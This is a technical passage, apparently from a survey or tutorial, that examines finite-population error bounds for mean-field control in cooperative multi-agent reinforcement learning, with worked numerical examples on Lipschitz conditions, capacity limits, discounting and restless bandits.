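The next step is to compare the rewards. At time t, the team's reward depends on the actual action distribution νₜᴺ. By the Lipschitz condition on the reward, replacing νₜᴺ with ν̃ₜ changes the expected reward by at most L_r√(8 ln 2 · |U|/N). After that replacement, the team's expected average reward equals the expectation of r(μₜᴺ, πₜ), the aggregated reward of an infinite population at μₜᴺ. There is no further sampling error because the randomness in individual actions averages out in the expectation.

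What remains is the difference between r at μₜᴺ and r at μₜ. The aggregated reward has Lipschitz constant R + 2L_r. The part 2L_r arises like the 2L_P above, through the state and action distributions. The R is present even if no agent's reward depends on the others, because the team's average changes when agents move between good states and bad ones. This is where the proof uses the bound on rewards. The policy's reaction contributes another factor of 1 + L_Π, and so

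|J_N(π) − J(π)| ≤ Σₜ γᵗ [ (R + 2L_r)(1 + L_Π)δₜ + L_r√(8 ln 2 · |U|/N) ].

The discount condition enters only now. Since δₜ can grow like Sᵗ, the sum contains the series of (γS)ᵗ, which converges only if γS < 1. With the formula for δₜ substituted, the sum simplifies to C/√N with

C = √(8 ln 2) · { (R + 2L_r)(1 + L_Π)(2√|X| + L_P√|U|) · γ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γS)] + L_r√|U| / (1 − γ) }.

The last line of the published proof is missing a factor of 1 + L_Π in its first part, although the factor appears in an earlier line of the same calculation. This error doesn't affect the rate, but it makes the constant too small by at most that factor.

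### The constant in numbers

Suppose there are two states and two actions, R = L_r = 1, L_P = L_Π = 0.1 and γ = 0.7. These values are favourable because the population has only a weak influence on transitions and policies, the state and action spaces are as small as they can usefully be, and a reward ten steps away counts for less than 3% of an immediate one. Even so, they are close to the limit of what the theorem covers. S is 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32, so γS is 0.924, and the condition γS < 1 would fail at γ = 0.76.

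The sampling terms add up to a = 6.99 per step, with 3.33 from the next states, 3.33 from the direct effect of the sampled actions and 0.33 from those actions' effect on everyone's transitions. The factor γ/[(1 − γ)(1 − γS)] is 30.7, and R + 2L_r is 3. The first part of C is therefore 3 × 1.1 × 6.99 × 30.7, or about 709, and the second part adds 11, so the evaluation gap is at most 720/√N. The published formula omits the factor of 1.1 and gives 655/√N.

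An agent's discounted total here lies between −3.33 and 3.33, so a bound above 6.67 is uninformative. The bound is 72 at N = 100 and 14.4 at N = 2,500. It drops below 6.67 only at about 11,700 agents, or 9,700 with the published formula. The bound on the policy gap, 2C/√N, drops below 6.67 only at about 46,600 agents. Guaranteeing an evaluation gap of at most 0.1 would require 52 million agents.

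### Why a correct bound can be this loose

The bound C/√N must hold for every policy and every system that satisfies the conditions with these constants. The proof therefore uses the worst case at each inequality, though the same system may not be the worst case for all of them.

A simple system that meets the conditions shows how far the bound can exceed the true evaluation gap. Each agent's next state is set by its own fair coin toss, whatever the agent does, and every agent's reward is −2|m − 1/2|, where m is the fraction of agents in state 1. An even number of agents, N, start evenly split. In the infinite model, the split stays even and the value is zero. In the finite team, the expected penalty after each round of tosses is about 0.80/√N, and the discounted total from the first round onwards is about 1.86/√N. With 10,000 agents, the true evaluation gap is 0.019 and the bound is 7.2.

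Transitions and policies in this system don't depend on the population at all, so 0.1 is arguably too large for L_P and L_Π. Even with both set to zero, the formula gives 167/√N, about ninety times the true value. The policy gap is exactly zero, because the actions have no effect and all policies are equally good.

Part of the looseness comes from the sampling bounds. For N independent draws over |X| states, a variance calculation bounds the expected l1 error by √((|X| − 1)/N). With two states this is 1/√N, whereas the proof uses 3.33/√N. Using the smaller bound in every sampling term reduces C from 720 to 216 without changing the rest of the argument. Mondal and Agarwal's theorem, which covers several classes of agents, gives 544 when there is only one class.

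| Version of the bound | C | N at which C/√N falls below 6.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, factor 1 + L_Π restored | 720 | 11,700 |
| Gu and colleagues, as published | 655 | 9,700 |
| Mondal and Agarwal, one class | 544 | 6,700 |
| First row with variance-based sampling terms | 216 | 1,050 |

Every row describes the same systems, so the differences come entirely from how tight the inequalities in each calculation are. The figure of 720 therefore depends on the calculation and is not a property of the team.

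The recursion also makes the bound much looser than necessary. At N = 10,000, the bound on δₜ is 0.07 after one step, 0.16 after two and 0.66 after five, and from the ninth step on it exceeds 2, the largest possible l1 distance. The proof still adds these impossible values, which make up almost two-thirds of the discounted sum of the δₜ. The reward error in a single step can't exceed 2 either, since rewards lie between −1 and 1. Capping each step's reward error at 2 reduces the overall bound at N = 10,000 from 7.2 to about 2.3.

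Finally, the proof adds the absolute values of the errors, so its bound ignores any cancellation between errors in opposite directions. In the example with a hundred agents, the next-state and action errors were +3 and +2 percentage points, and the inherited error was −1.5. The actual difference from the infinite model was 3.5 points, but the triangle inequality gives a bound of 6.5. The proof also ignores cancellation across repeated runs. If the reward in the coin-tossing system were m itself, runs with too many agents in state 1 would balance those with too few, and the evaluation gap would be zero for every N, but the proof would still give a bound of order 1/√N.

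### What "independent of N" covers

C does not depend on N, so it only has to be calculated once for teams of every size, but it can still be very large. For a team of fifty, the bound 720/√N is about 102, fifteen times the largest possible gap, so any evidence that MFC works at that size has to come from elsewhere, such as the traffic experiment that Gu and colleagues also report.

The independence also holds only if everything else in the formula stays fixed as the team grows. Mondal and Agarwal separately assume that the reward and the transition rule may depend on the population's distribution but not on its size. Suppose that each car on a road delays every other car by 0.01 hours. With a fraction m of N cars on the road, the delay is about 0.01Nm hours. A change in m is half the l1 distance between the two distributions, so the Lipschitz constant in that distance is 0.005N, which is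 0.5 for a hundred cars and 50 for ten thousand. Both R and L_r grow in proportion to N, so C does too, and C/√N increases with team size. If the city widens the road in proportion to N, so that the delay depends on m alone, the theorem applies again.

The number of states also has to stay fixed. With a hundred states, five actions and the other constants as before, C is about 4,840, and the bound falls below 6.67 only beyond 500,000 agents. Robots whose state is their position on a warehouse floor could easily have a hundred states. If the floor grows with the fleet, with one cell for every ten robots, then |X|/N and the sampling terms stay constant, and the bound does not shrink. The law of large numbers requires many agents in each state, or at least many more agents than states.

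Gu and colleagues also describe their learning algorithm as independent of N. Here they mean that the number of training steps does not depend on how many agents will later use the policy, because the algorithm learns from the infinite model. Its error in estimating the N-agent problem's values has one part of order 1/√N and another proportional to ε, the width of the grid that covers the distributions and rules. A larger team does not reduce the grid error. With the constants above, one of the grid terms alone is 125ε, which is 1.25 at ε = 0.01, and a grid of that width has on the order of a million points.

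## What Lipschitz rewards, transitions and policies do, and what happens without them

The 1/√N bound assumes that rewards, transitions and policies are Lipschitz. The condition on rewards ensures that a small random difference between the team's distribution and the mean field changes the team's reward at that step only slightly. The conditions on transitions and policies limit how much the difference changes the distribution at the next step. Small examples that break one condition at a time show how much each one matters.

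### Rewards

In the balance problem, the penalty is |F − 1/2|, where F is the fraction of agents choosing 1. Under the MFC policy of tossing fair coins, a team of a hundred has an expected penalty of about 0.040. If the penalty is (F − 1/2)² instead, its expected value under the same policy is the variance of F, which is 1/(4N) for N agents, or 0.0025 for a hundred. A controller who assigns fifty agents to each side still incurs no penalty, so the policy gap is also 0.0025.

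Both penalties have Lipschitz constant 1/2, but they differ near the target F = 1/2. The absolute penalty has a corner there, so a deviation of 0.05 is penalized by 0.05, while the squared penalty is flat there and penalizes the same deviation by only 0.0025. A Lipschitz reward therefore guarantees a loss of order 1/√N at worst, and the loss can be much smaller if the reward is smooth.

Now suppose the team earns 1 if exactly half of the agents choose 1, and nothing otherwise. In the infinite population the coin toss produces an exact split, so the MFC value is 1. A hundred agents who toss coins split exactly with probability 0.080, and this probability falls towards zero like √(2/(πN)), so the MFC policy gets worse as the team grows. A controller who assigns the choices earns 1 for every even N. For odd N an exact split is impossible, so every policy earns 0. The value gap therefore alternates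 between 0 and 1 as N increases and does not converge.

Steep rewards can behave in much the same way in teams of moderate size. Suppose that the reward falls linearly from 1 at F = 1/2 to 0 at F = 0.4 and F = 0.6. This reward is Lipschitz with constant 5, so the theorem of Gu and colleagues covers it. Yet a hundred agents tossing coins earn only 0.61, because a typical deviation of 0.05 halves the reward. With 10,000 agents, the typical deviation is 0.005 and they earn 0.96. If the slope doubles, the team must be four times as large to keep the loss the same.

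### A capacity limit and a safety margin

Rewards with jumps are common in engineering, because many systems have a capacity. Suppose N agents share a communication link and each decides whether to send. The reward is the fraction F who send, unless F exceeds the link's capacity c, in which case the link fails and the reward is 0.

An infinite population does best when a fraction c of its agents send, so under the MFC policy each agent sends with probability c, and the MFC value is c. In a finite team, a controller that picks the individual senders can let through the largest whole number of agents not above cN. The team's best reward is therefore within 1/N of c, and the gap between the two values vanishes as N grows. But when the agents decide independently, F exceeds c about half the time and the team then earns nothing, so its expected reward is about c/2. For c = 0.5, it is exactly 0.25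 for every even N.

| Team's reward | Lipschitz constant | Policy gap, N = 100 | Policy gap, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −(F − 1/2)² | 1/2 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| −\|F − 1/2\| | 1/2 | 0.040 | 0.0040 |
| Linear from 1 at F = 0.5 to 0 at 0.4 and 0.6 | 5 | 0.39 | 0.040 |
| F if F ≤ 0.5, otherwise 0 | none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 if F = 0.5, otherwise 0 | none | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The benchmark class in the table contains every assignment of choices to agents, and the MFC policy is a fair coin in every row.

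The link fails so often because the MFC solution is exactly at the limit. A jump elsewhere does little harm. If the reward is F(1 − F) up to F = 0.8 and zero beyond, the best fraction is 1/2. With a hundred agents, the probability that F exceeds 0.8 is below two in a hundred million, and the team loses 0.0025, nearly all of it from the curvature of F(1 − F). So the Lipschitz condition is sufficient for a small loss but not necessary. In capacity problems, though, the reward usually rises right up to the limit, which puts the MFC solution there.

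The repair is to aim lower. Let each agent send with probability q = c − η for some margin η. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent draws, gives

P(F > c) ≤ exp(−2Nη²).

Choosing η = √(ln N/(2N)) makes the right-hand side 1/N. The expected reward is the mean of F minus the part lost to overloads, and an overload loses at most 1, so

expected reward ≥ q − P(F > c) ≥ c − √(ln N/(2N)) − 1/N.

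With c = 0.5 and N = 10,000, the margin is 0.0215 and the guaranteed reward is about 0.478. This compares with 0.25 without the margin and 0.5 for a controller that chooses which agents send. With N = 100, the margin is 0.15 and the guaranteed reward is 0.34. The loss shrinks like √(ln N/N), slightly more slowly than 1/√N.

This margin is somewhat cautious. At N = 10,000 the true chance of an overload is roughly one in 100,000, well below the bound of one in 10,000. A margin of about 0.0135 would give the highest reward, around 0.485. A designer who can simulate the real team could find this margin directly.

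### Transitions

A threshold in the dynamics can cause a longer-lasting error, because it makes the finite team and the infinite model evolve differently. Suppose that each agent runs a machine. All agents begin in a waiting state and decide at time 0 whether to switch their machines on. An agent receives a reward of −2 for switching on and a reward of 1 at every later step at which its machine is on. From time 1, if at least half of the machines are on, all of them are on at the next step, and otherwise all of them are off. The discount factor is 0.9.

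Switching on one more machine costs 2 and directly earns back only 0.9, so the planner wants exactly half of the population to switch on. The average cost is 1, the discounted reward at time 1 is 0.45, and from time 2 everyone earns 1 per step, which is worth 8.1 after discounting. The MFC value is therefore −1 + 0.45 + 8.1 = 7.55.

If a hundred agents follow this policy by tossing coins, at least half switch on in 54% of runs. In the other 46%, every machine goes off at time 2 and stays off. The expected total is about 3.8, and it falls to 3.5 as N grows. A controller who chooses which fifty agents switch on gets the full 7.55. In this example an agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, and the policy does not depend on the distribution, so the loss comes entirely from the transitions. In the long run, about 54% of the machines are on when averaged over runs, but in each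 run either all of them are on or none are.

The safety margin works here too, but in the opposite direction. If 10,000 agents each switch on with probability 0.5215, the margin lowers the reward by about 0.024 and the chance of failure is at most one in 10,000, so the expected total is at least 7.52.

A threshold does no harm if it varies independently from agent to agent. Suppose each machine draws a new threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 at every step, and is on at the next step if the fraction of machines now on, m, exceeds that threshold. Each machine still switches abruptly, but its probability of being on at the next step is m, and so varies smoothly with m. Motte and Pham (2022), in *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process*, make this point about finite state spaces in general. For a fixed random draw, an agent's next state cannot change continuously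 with the distribution, because it can only jump from one state to another. They therefore require the transitions to be Lipschitz only after averaging over the agent's own randomness. Gu and colleagues' condition is similar, since it also concerns probabilities.

### Policies

The designer chooses the policy, but not the rewards or transitions. Requiring the policy to be Lipschitz restricts that choice and can exclude the best policy, even when the rewards and transitions are Lipschitz.

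Suppose a team wants to gather in one place. All agents start in a waiting state, and at time 1 each lands in state 0 or state 1 by a fair coin toss. The team then earns |2m − 1| per step, where m is the fraction of agents in state 1. This reward is 1 when all agents are in the same state and 0 when they are evenly divided. An agent can change state at any step for a penalty of 1, and the change always succeeds. The discount factor is again 0.9. The reward is Lipschitz with constant 1, and the transitions do not depend on the population.

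The best policy is for the smaller group to join the larger. An agent in state 0 therefore stays if m is slightly below 1/2 and moves if m is slightly above. The policy jumps at m = 1/2 because gathering in state 0 and gathering in state 1 are equally good there but require opposite rules. Having everyone move with probability 1/2 doesn't help, because the population stays evenly divided.

More generally, suppose a policy uses the same rule at every time after landing and changes continuously with m. To gather the team, it must reduce m when m is small and increase m when m is large, so it leaves some fraction in between unchanged. If the policy treats the two states alike, that fraction is 1/2. The infinite population lands at 1/2, so under such a policy it would stay divided forever and earn nothing.

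A Lipschitz policy can avoid this problem by following a timetable. *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* (2024) distinguishes closed-loop control, in which agents react to the observed distribution, from open-loop control, in which they use an estimate of it computed in advance from the deterministic mean-field recursion. The timetable "everyone in state 1 moves to state 0 at time 1" doesn't depend on the distribution, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. It is optimal in the infinite model, where it gives a return of 7.65. A team of a hundred earns 7.72 with it, because a random imbalance brings some reward at time 1. The same team earns 7.76 if its agents instead join the larger group.

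Gu and colleagues' corollary bounding the value gap assumes that both problems have Lipschitz optimal policies. For the infinite population, a timetable can often satisfy this assumption when the starting distribution is known. The finite team's optimal policy has to respond to chance, and in the gathering problem it does so discontinuously. The corollary therefore does not apply there, although the value gap is only 0.11 for a hundred agents and shrinks like 1/√N.

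Dropping the Lipschitz condition on policies would allow some very bad ones. Under one such policy, everyone gathers in state 0 if exactly half of the agents are in each state, and otherwise everyone stays put. The infinite population splits exactly in half, gathers, and earns the optimal total of 7.65. A team of 100 agents misses the exact split 92% of the time and then stays scattered, so its expected total is 1.3. For 10,000 agents, the expected total is only 0.13. The policy is optimal on the path that the infinite population takes but useless at other distributions, which is where a finite team almost always is. A Lipschitz condition excludes such policies because it forces similar behaviour at similar distributions.

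### Guarantees without a condition on the policy

Bayraktar and colleagues assume only that the state and action spaces are compact (closed and bounded) and that the cost and the dynamics are Lipschitz, with constants K_c and K_f, in the agent's state, its action and the population distribution. They then show that the optimal value changes gradually with the distribution, without assuming anything about the form of the optimal policy.

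Their argument compares two teams of the same size with slightly different distributions. Pair each agent in one team with an agent in the other so that the average distance within pairs equals the Wasserstein distance W between the two distributions. Now give both members of each pair the same action. Their costs differ on average by at most 2K_cW, once through their own states and once through the population. For the same reason, the teams' next distributions differ by at most 2K_fW. Repeating this step and adding up the discounted differences gives

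|V_N(μ) − V_N(μ′)| ≤ 2K_c/(1 − 2γK_f) · W(μ, μ′), provided that 2γK_f < 1.

One team can therefore copy the other's best plan with little loss of reward. The result holds for every N and, in the limit, for the infinite population.

This explains why the jump in the gathering problem is harmless. At m = 0.49 the best plan is to gather in state 0, with a penalty of 0.49. If the team instead uses the rule for m = 0.51 and gathers in state 1, the penalty is 0.51 and the later rewards are the same, so the team loses only 0.02. When the optimal value is continuous, an optimal policy can jump only where the rules on either side of the jump are about equally good.

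Bayraktar and colleagues also construct deliberately discontinuous policies. They solve the infinite-population problem only for distributions that n agents can form, with n much smaller than the real team, and store one rule for each. The controller then issues the rule for the stored distribution nearest to the observed one. With two states and n = 100, for instance, if a fraction 0.437 of the agents is in the first state, the controller issues the rule for 0.44. For finite state spaces, the regret in the infinite-population problem is at most a constant times the largest distance from any distribution to the nearest stored one. In this example, that largest distance is 0.01 in l1 distance.

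A less demanding version of the method observes n randomly chosen agents instead of all of them. The bound then includes the expected sampling error, which can reach 0.08 for n = 100.

Motte and Pham provide the step from the infinite population to N agents. They take a policy that comes within ε of the maximum in the Bellman equation at every distribution. Each agent then applies the policy to its own state and the empirical distribution, using its own random draw. For finite state sets, the loss is at most a constant times

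ε + M_N^κ, with κ = min{1, |ln γ| / ln(2K_F)} when 2K_F > 1.

Here K_F is the Lipschitz constant of the averaged dynamics, and M_N is the largest expected Wasserstein distance between a distribution and N independent draws from it, which is of order 1/√N for finite sets. The benchmark class is very broad, since each agent can follow a different policy and react to every other agent's randomness. The MFC policy may depend on the distribution in any way, even discontinuously. It must be nearly optimal at every distribution, which allows the rule of joining the larger group but excludes the rule that works only at an exact split.

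The proof compares the two Bellman equations instead of following the two systems through time. Suppose inserting the MFC value V into the right-hand side of the N-agent equation gives a result within e of V. The N-agent value V_N solves its own equation, and the right-hand side shrinks differences by the factor γ. The largest difference between V_N and V is therefore at most γ times itself plus e, and so at most e/(1 − γ). The proof uses only the policy's performance in a single step of the equation, so the policy need not be continuous. *Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise* (Mekkaoui and Pham, 2026) extends this method to agents that are not identical, and again constructs near-optimal policies for the finite team from near-optimal policies for the limit.

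The guaranteed rate is slow when the discount factor γ is close to 1. If agents can stay in their current states, K_F is at least 1, because two agents who stay in different states remain the same distance apart. With K_F = 1 and γ = 0.9, κ is 0.15, and halving M_N^κ takes about 9,000 times as many agents. The gathering problem has these constants, yet its true value gap falls like 1/√N. The bound must also cover problems whose value functions are much less regular, and *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* gives an example in which the transitions are Lipschitz but the value function is not.

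### Limits on cumulative cost

A designer can also impose a limit as a separate constraint instead of building it into the reward. *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2024) studies teams whose agents incur costs as well as earn rewards, such as the money spent on repairing infrastructure after a disaster. The controller maximises the average discounted reward while keeping the average expected discounted cost at or below zero. Subtracting a constant from the cost at each step converts any other limit to zero.

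The constraint complicates the comparison between the two problems. A policy that just meets the limit in the infinite model may exceed it in the real team, and the reverse can happen too, so the two problems choose from different sets of policies. Mondal and colleagues assume that:

- the boundedness and Lipschitz conditions of the unconstrained theorem hold, for costs as well as rewards;
- γS_P < 1, where S_P = 1 + 2L_P + L_Π(1 + L_P) plays the part of S in the unconstrained theorem;
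- some policy meets the limit with room to spare, so that the team's discounted cost is at most −ζ₀ for some ζ₀ > 0.

Let G_R and G_C be the bounds on the evaluation gap for rewards and for costs. Both are of order (√|X| + √|U|)/√N. The designer solves the MFC problem with the stricter limit −G_C and gives the resulting policy to the team. Since the team's cost differs from the model's by at most G_C, the team meets the original limit. The theorem also bounds the policy gap by

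2G_R + G_C · 4R/(ζ₀(1 − γ)),

where R is the largest possible reward, for all N above some threshold. The loss is therefore of order 1/√N.

The proof places the MFC problem, with limit −G_C, between two versions of the N-agent problem, with limits 0 and −2G_C. Every policy allowed in the N-agent problem under −2G_C is allowed in the MFC problem, and every policy allowed in the MFC problem is allowed in the N-agent problem under 0. Up to an error of G_R, the MFC value therefore lies between the optimal values of the two N-agent problems. To show that these two values are close, Mondal and colleagues use the fact that the optimal value is a concave function of the limit. Tightening the limit by 2G_C therefore lowers the optimal value by at most a fraction 2G_C/ζ₀ of the drop from tightening it by ζ₀, and that drop is never more than 2R/(1 − γ).

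As in the unconstrained case, the constants are large. If costs have the same bound and Lipschitz constant as rewards, the values from the earlier numerical example give G_C = 542/√N. The proof requires 2G_C < ζ₀, so with ζ₀ = 1 it applies only to teams of more than about 1.2 million agents. The bound on the loss becomes informative at about 1.6 million.

Mondal and colleagues also simulate firms that can pay to improve their products, with a limit on each firm's average discounted spending. As the number of firms grows, spending stays below the limit and the team's reward under the learned MFC policy approaches the infinite model's prediction, though this comparison measures only the evaluation gap.

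A limit on expected cumulative cost is much weaker than a limit on the link's load at every step. Suppose the link can carry 50 agents at once, and each of 100 agents independently sends with probability 0.5 at every step. The expected discounted load exactly meets a constraint set at the link's capacity, yet more than 50 agents send in 46% of steps, overloading the link. Counting overloads as the cost would capture what the designer wants, but that cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the capacity, so it violates the Lipschitz condition. Mondal and colleagues leave limits on instantaneous costs to future work.

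For the link, the earlier margin extends easily to many steps. The probability of any overload in T steps is at most T exp(−2Nη²), so a margin of

η = √(ln(T/δ)/(2N))

keeps it below δ. With 10,000 agents, a margin of 0.024 gives a 99% chance of getting through a thousand steps without an overload, and this is only slightly more than the 0.0215 used for a single step. But no margin rules out an overload completely while the agents decide independently, because there is always some chance that they all send at once. If the limit must never be broken, the controller has to name the senders, and when cN is not a whole number it has to round down.

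## How errors build up over time

The 1/√N bound requires γS < 1, where S = (2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) limits how much an existing error can grow in one step. Otherwise the errors may grow like Sᵗ, faster than the discount weights γᵗ shrink.

### What the discount condition demands

In the earlier numerical example, S is 1.32, so γ has to stay below about 0.76, which limits the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), to about four steps. Reinforcement learning practitioners usually choose discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99, which give horizons of ten to a hundred steps.

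At γ = 0.99 the condition allows almost no interaction. S must be below 1.0101, so even if the policy ignores the population (L_Π = 0), L_P can be at most about 0.005. In the computer network, a susceptible machine's chance of infection could then rise by at most about half a percentage point as the infected share of the other machines went from zero to one, an effect so weak that a mean-field model would hardly be needed.

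### Convergence without the condition

When γS exceeds 1, the proof of Gu and colleagues gives no bound at all. But the l1 distance between two distributions never exceeds 2, so the errors cannot keep growing. Let K be the constant for which the one-step recursion bounds the error at time t by K·Sᵗ/√N. The discounted sum of the errors is then at most

Σₜ γᵗ min(2, K·Sᵗ/√N).

The growing bound reaches 2 at time t* = ln(2√N/K)/ln S. Up to t* the terms grow like (γS)ᵗ, so the last few dominate. After t* they are 2γᵗ and shrink. Both parts of the sum are therefore of order γ^(t*), and

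γ^(t*) = (K/(2√N))^(ln(1/γ)/ln S).

The bound still goes to zero as N grows, but only like N^(−κ), where κ = ln(1/γ)/(2 ln S). In the borderline case γS = 1, it goes to zero like (ln N)/√N.

| γ | Largest S that the condition allows | Exponent κ at S = 1.32 | Increase in N needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 6 times |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.19 | 39 times |
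| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 1,800 times |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 4×10¹⁶ times |

With γ = 0.95 and the other constants from the earlier numerical example, the discounted sum of the distances is at most 29 for 10,000 agents and 20 for a million. The sum would be 38 if the two distributions were always as far apart as possible, so neither bound is much use to a designer.

In *Mean-field Markov decision processes with common noise and open-loop controls*, Motte and Pham (2019) derive the same kind of exponent. For finite state and action sets, 2K_F replaces S in the exponent above, where K_F is the Lipschitz constant of the averaged dynamics. The policy's Lipschitz constant doesn't appear because their controls are open-loop. Each agent acts on its own past noise and the common noise, so it takes the same actions in the finite and infinite systems. Motte and Pham describe the two phases similarly.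 Early on, the regularity of the dynamics keeps the systems close. Later they drift apart, but the bounded state space limits the drift and discounting makes it unimportant.

Motte and Pham (2022) instead derive the same exponent from the value function. If the population distribution changes by a small distance W, the optimal value changes by at most a constant times W to that power.

A small example shows that the slow rate can occur. Suppose there are two states, and an agent's next state is 1 with probability 1/2 + 1.32(m − 1/2), cut off at 0 and 1, where m is the fraction of agents now in state 1. Actions have no effect. The team starts evenly split and earns |2m − 1| at each step. The infinite population stays evenly split and earns nothing. In a finite team, chance produces a small imbalance, which grows by about 32% per step until all agents are in the same state, where they stay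 and earn 1 per step. A team of 10,000 typically takes about 17 steps to get there, and a team of a million about 25. At γ = 0.95, those eight extra steps reduce the evaluation gap by only about a third, although the team is a hundred times as large.

This kind of convergence depends on bounded states. Bayraktar and colleagues give an example in which each agent's state increases at every step by the population's average state, so the average doubles each time. If the cost is the agent's state, the discounted cost is zero when all agents start at 0, but when they all start at 1 it is Σₜ(2γ)ᵗ, which is infinite for γ ≥ 1/2. The same dynamics can make a finite team's cost differ from that of the infinite population. Suppose each agent starts at −1 or 1 by a fair coin toss, and the cost is the absolute value of the average. The infinite population's average stays at zero, and so does its cost.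 A finite team's average has an expected absolute value of about 0.8/√N at the start and doubles at every step, so for γ ≥ 1/2 the team's expected discounted cost is infinite however large the team is.

### Long-run average reward

Many systems run indefinitely, and their operators care about the average reward per step,

lim as T → ∞ of (1/T) Σₜ E[reward at time t], with t running from 0 to T − 1.

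The long-run average criterion gives no extra weight to early rewards. The argument above does not extend to it, because the exponent κ approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

The result can also depend on whether the team size or the number of steps goes to infinity first. In the example with the growing imbalance, the average reward over any fixed number of steps goes to 0 as the team grows, because the imbalance takes longer to appear in larger teams. But for any fixed team size, the average goes to 1 as the number of steps grows. The infinite model describes the first case, while an operator who runs one team for years is in the second.

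### Restless bandits

The best-studied cooperative problem of this kind is the restless bandit. A planner has N identical projects, or arms, each with a finite set of states, and must activate exactly αN of them at every step. The arms are called restless because their states can change even when the planner does not activate them. They affect each other only through the shared limit on activations. Applications include machine maintenance and clinical trials. Computing the exact optimum is PSPACE-hard, so in practice the planner needs an approximation.

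Whittle proposed an index policy for restless bandits in 1988. He relaxed the budget so that αN of the N arms are active on average instead of at every step. With a penalty for each activation, the relaxed problem splits into a separate problem for each arm. The index of a state is the penalty at which activating an arm in that state and leaving it alone are equally good. Whittle's policy activates the αN arms with the highest indices, and he conjectured that its average reward per arm approaches the optimum as N grows.

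Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, proved that the index policy is asymptotically optimal if its fluid approximation has a globally stable equilibrium. The fluid approximation is a differential equation for an infinite population that follows the policy, and global stability means that the population approaches the same distribution from every starting point. They also found an example in which this condition fails and the policy is not asymptotically optimal, but their numerical work suggested that such cases are extremely rare and that the loss is minuscule. Weber and Weiss (1991), in *Addendum to 'On an index policy for restless bandits'*, showed that the equilibrium is always globally stable when the arms have three states.

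The counterexample concerns the policy gap of the index policy. In the same 1990 paper, Weber and Weiss show that the best possible reward per arm always approaches the optimal value of the relaxed problem, so the value gap vanishes even where the index policy remains suboptimal.

An index policy also differs from an optimal MFC policy in that it ranks the states the same way whatever the population distribution. An MFC controller chooses a rule for each distribution and takes into account where that rule will lead. Suppose the relaxed problem reaches its optimum at the steady distribution μ*, and the index policy keeps an infinite population there. The index policy is then optimal in the infinite model if the population starts at μ*. But a finite team is never exactly at μ*, and if the index policy does not bring it back, the team may settle into a worse pattern. A policy that is optimal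 from every distribution would steer the team back towards μ* whenever that raised the long-run average. *An Optimal-Control Approach to Infinite-Horizon Restless Bandits* (2024) uses optimal control in this sense.

An arm's transitions depend only on its own state and action, so L_P = 0 and S = 1 + L_Π. Any growth in the errors must therefore come from the policy's response to the population. The budget makes this response unavoidable, because when too many arms are in high-priority states, the planner has to leave some of them inactive.

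### Doing without a global attractor

For a long time, later results still assumed Weber and Weiss's condition, which Hong, Xie and colleagues (2023) call the uniform global attractor property in *Restless Bandits with Average Reward*. Gast, Gaujal and Yan (2020) proved in *Exponential Convergence Rate for the Asymptotic Optimality of Whittle Index Policy* that, under this condition, the index policy's loss shrinks exponentially in N unless the equilibrium is singular. But the condition is hard to check, and the main way to test it is by numerical simulation, as Hong, Xie and colleagues point out.

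Their own policy does not need it. Each arm has a simulated copy that follows the optimal policy of the relaxed single-arm problem. The copies are not subject to the budget and do not interact, so they stay independent, and in the long run the number choosing activation is αN with an error of order √N. The planner then gives the real arms the actions of their copies, changing only as many as the budget requires. When a real arm and its copy reach the same state, they move together from then on unless the budget forces the real arm to take a different action. The resulting loss is of order 1/√N. In discrete time, the proof assumes that each arm and its copy meet soon enough. In continuous time, it needs only the unichain condition, which says that an arm under any fixed policy has a single set of states that it keeps revisiting.

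One of their examples has eight states arranged in a ring. The action that moves an arm forward is activation in states 0 to 3 and rest in states 4 to 7. If the budget allows half the arms to be activated and the arms are evenly spread, every arm can take the action that moves it forward. If most of the arms are in states 0 to 3, the planner cannot activate them all, and many have to take the wrong action. A policy that depends only on the real states may never undo this crowding. The simulated copies spread out because the budget does not constrain them, and the real arms gradually follow.

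*Unichain and Aperiodicity are Sufficient for Asymptotic Optimality of Average-Reward Restless Bandits* (Hong and Xie, 2024) then obtained the 1/√N rate in discrete time without the assumption about meeting. Its only conditions are unichain and aperiodicity, which rules out arms that cycle through their states in a fixed rhythm. *Achieving Exponential Asymptotic Optimality in Average-Reward Restless Bandits without Global Attractor Assumption* (2024) recovered the exponential rate while requiring stability only near μ*.

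*Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends that paper's policy to problems with several budgets and more than two actions. The policy divides the arms into two sets. A rule designed to work well near μ* controls the first set, whose distribution is already close to μ*. The other arms follow the single-arm policy, which draws their distribution towards μ*, and the planner moves them into the first set as this happens. Local stability is enough because the planner applies the local rule only near μ*, where it works. The loss is of order 1/N under local stability, aperiodicity, the unichain condition and a non-degeneracy condition.

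Hong and colleagues also explain why strong results for a fixed number of steps do not settle the long-run problem. The error bounds can grow faster than the number of steps, so dividing by that number does not make them small. The policies also depend on the final date, which a system that runs indefinitely does not have.

All these results concern arms that interact only through a budget. If an arm's transitions also depended on other arms' states, the simulated copies would no longer be independent, and this argument would not apply.

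### Feedback that removes old errors

Even when agents influence each other's dynamics, control can stop errors from accumulating. Suppose the average state of a team is zero in the infinite model. In the finite team, chance adds an error with standard deviation σ/√N at every step, and any existing deviation grows by 10% per step if nobody corrects it. After fifty steps the standard deviation is about 256σ/√N, or 2.6σ for 10,000 agents. If the controller observes the average and subtracts half of it at each step, any existing deviation shrinks to 60% of its size per step, and the standard deviation never exceeds 1.25σ/√N. In the infinite model the correction is always zero, so a fixed schedule of actions that omits it performs equally well there.

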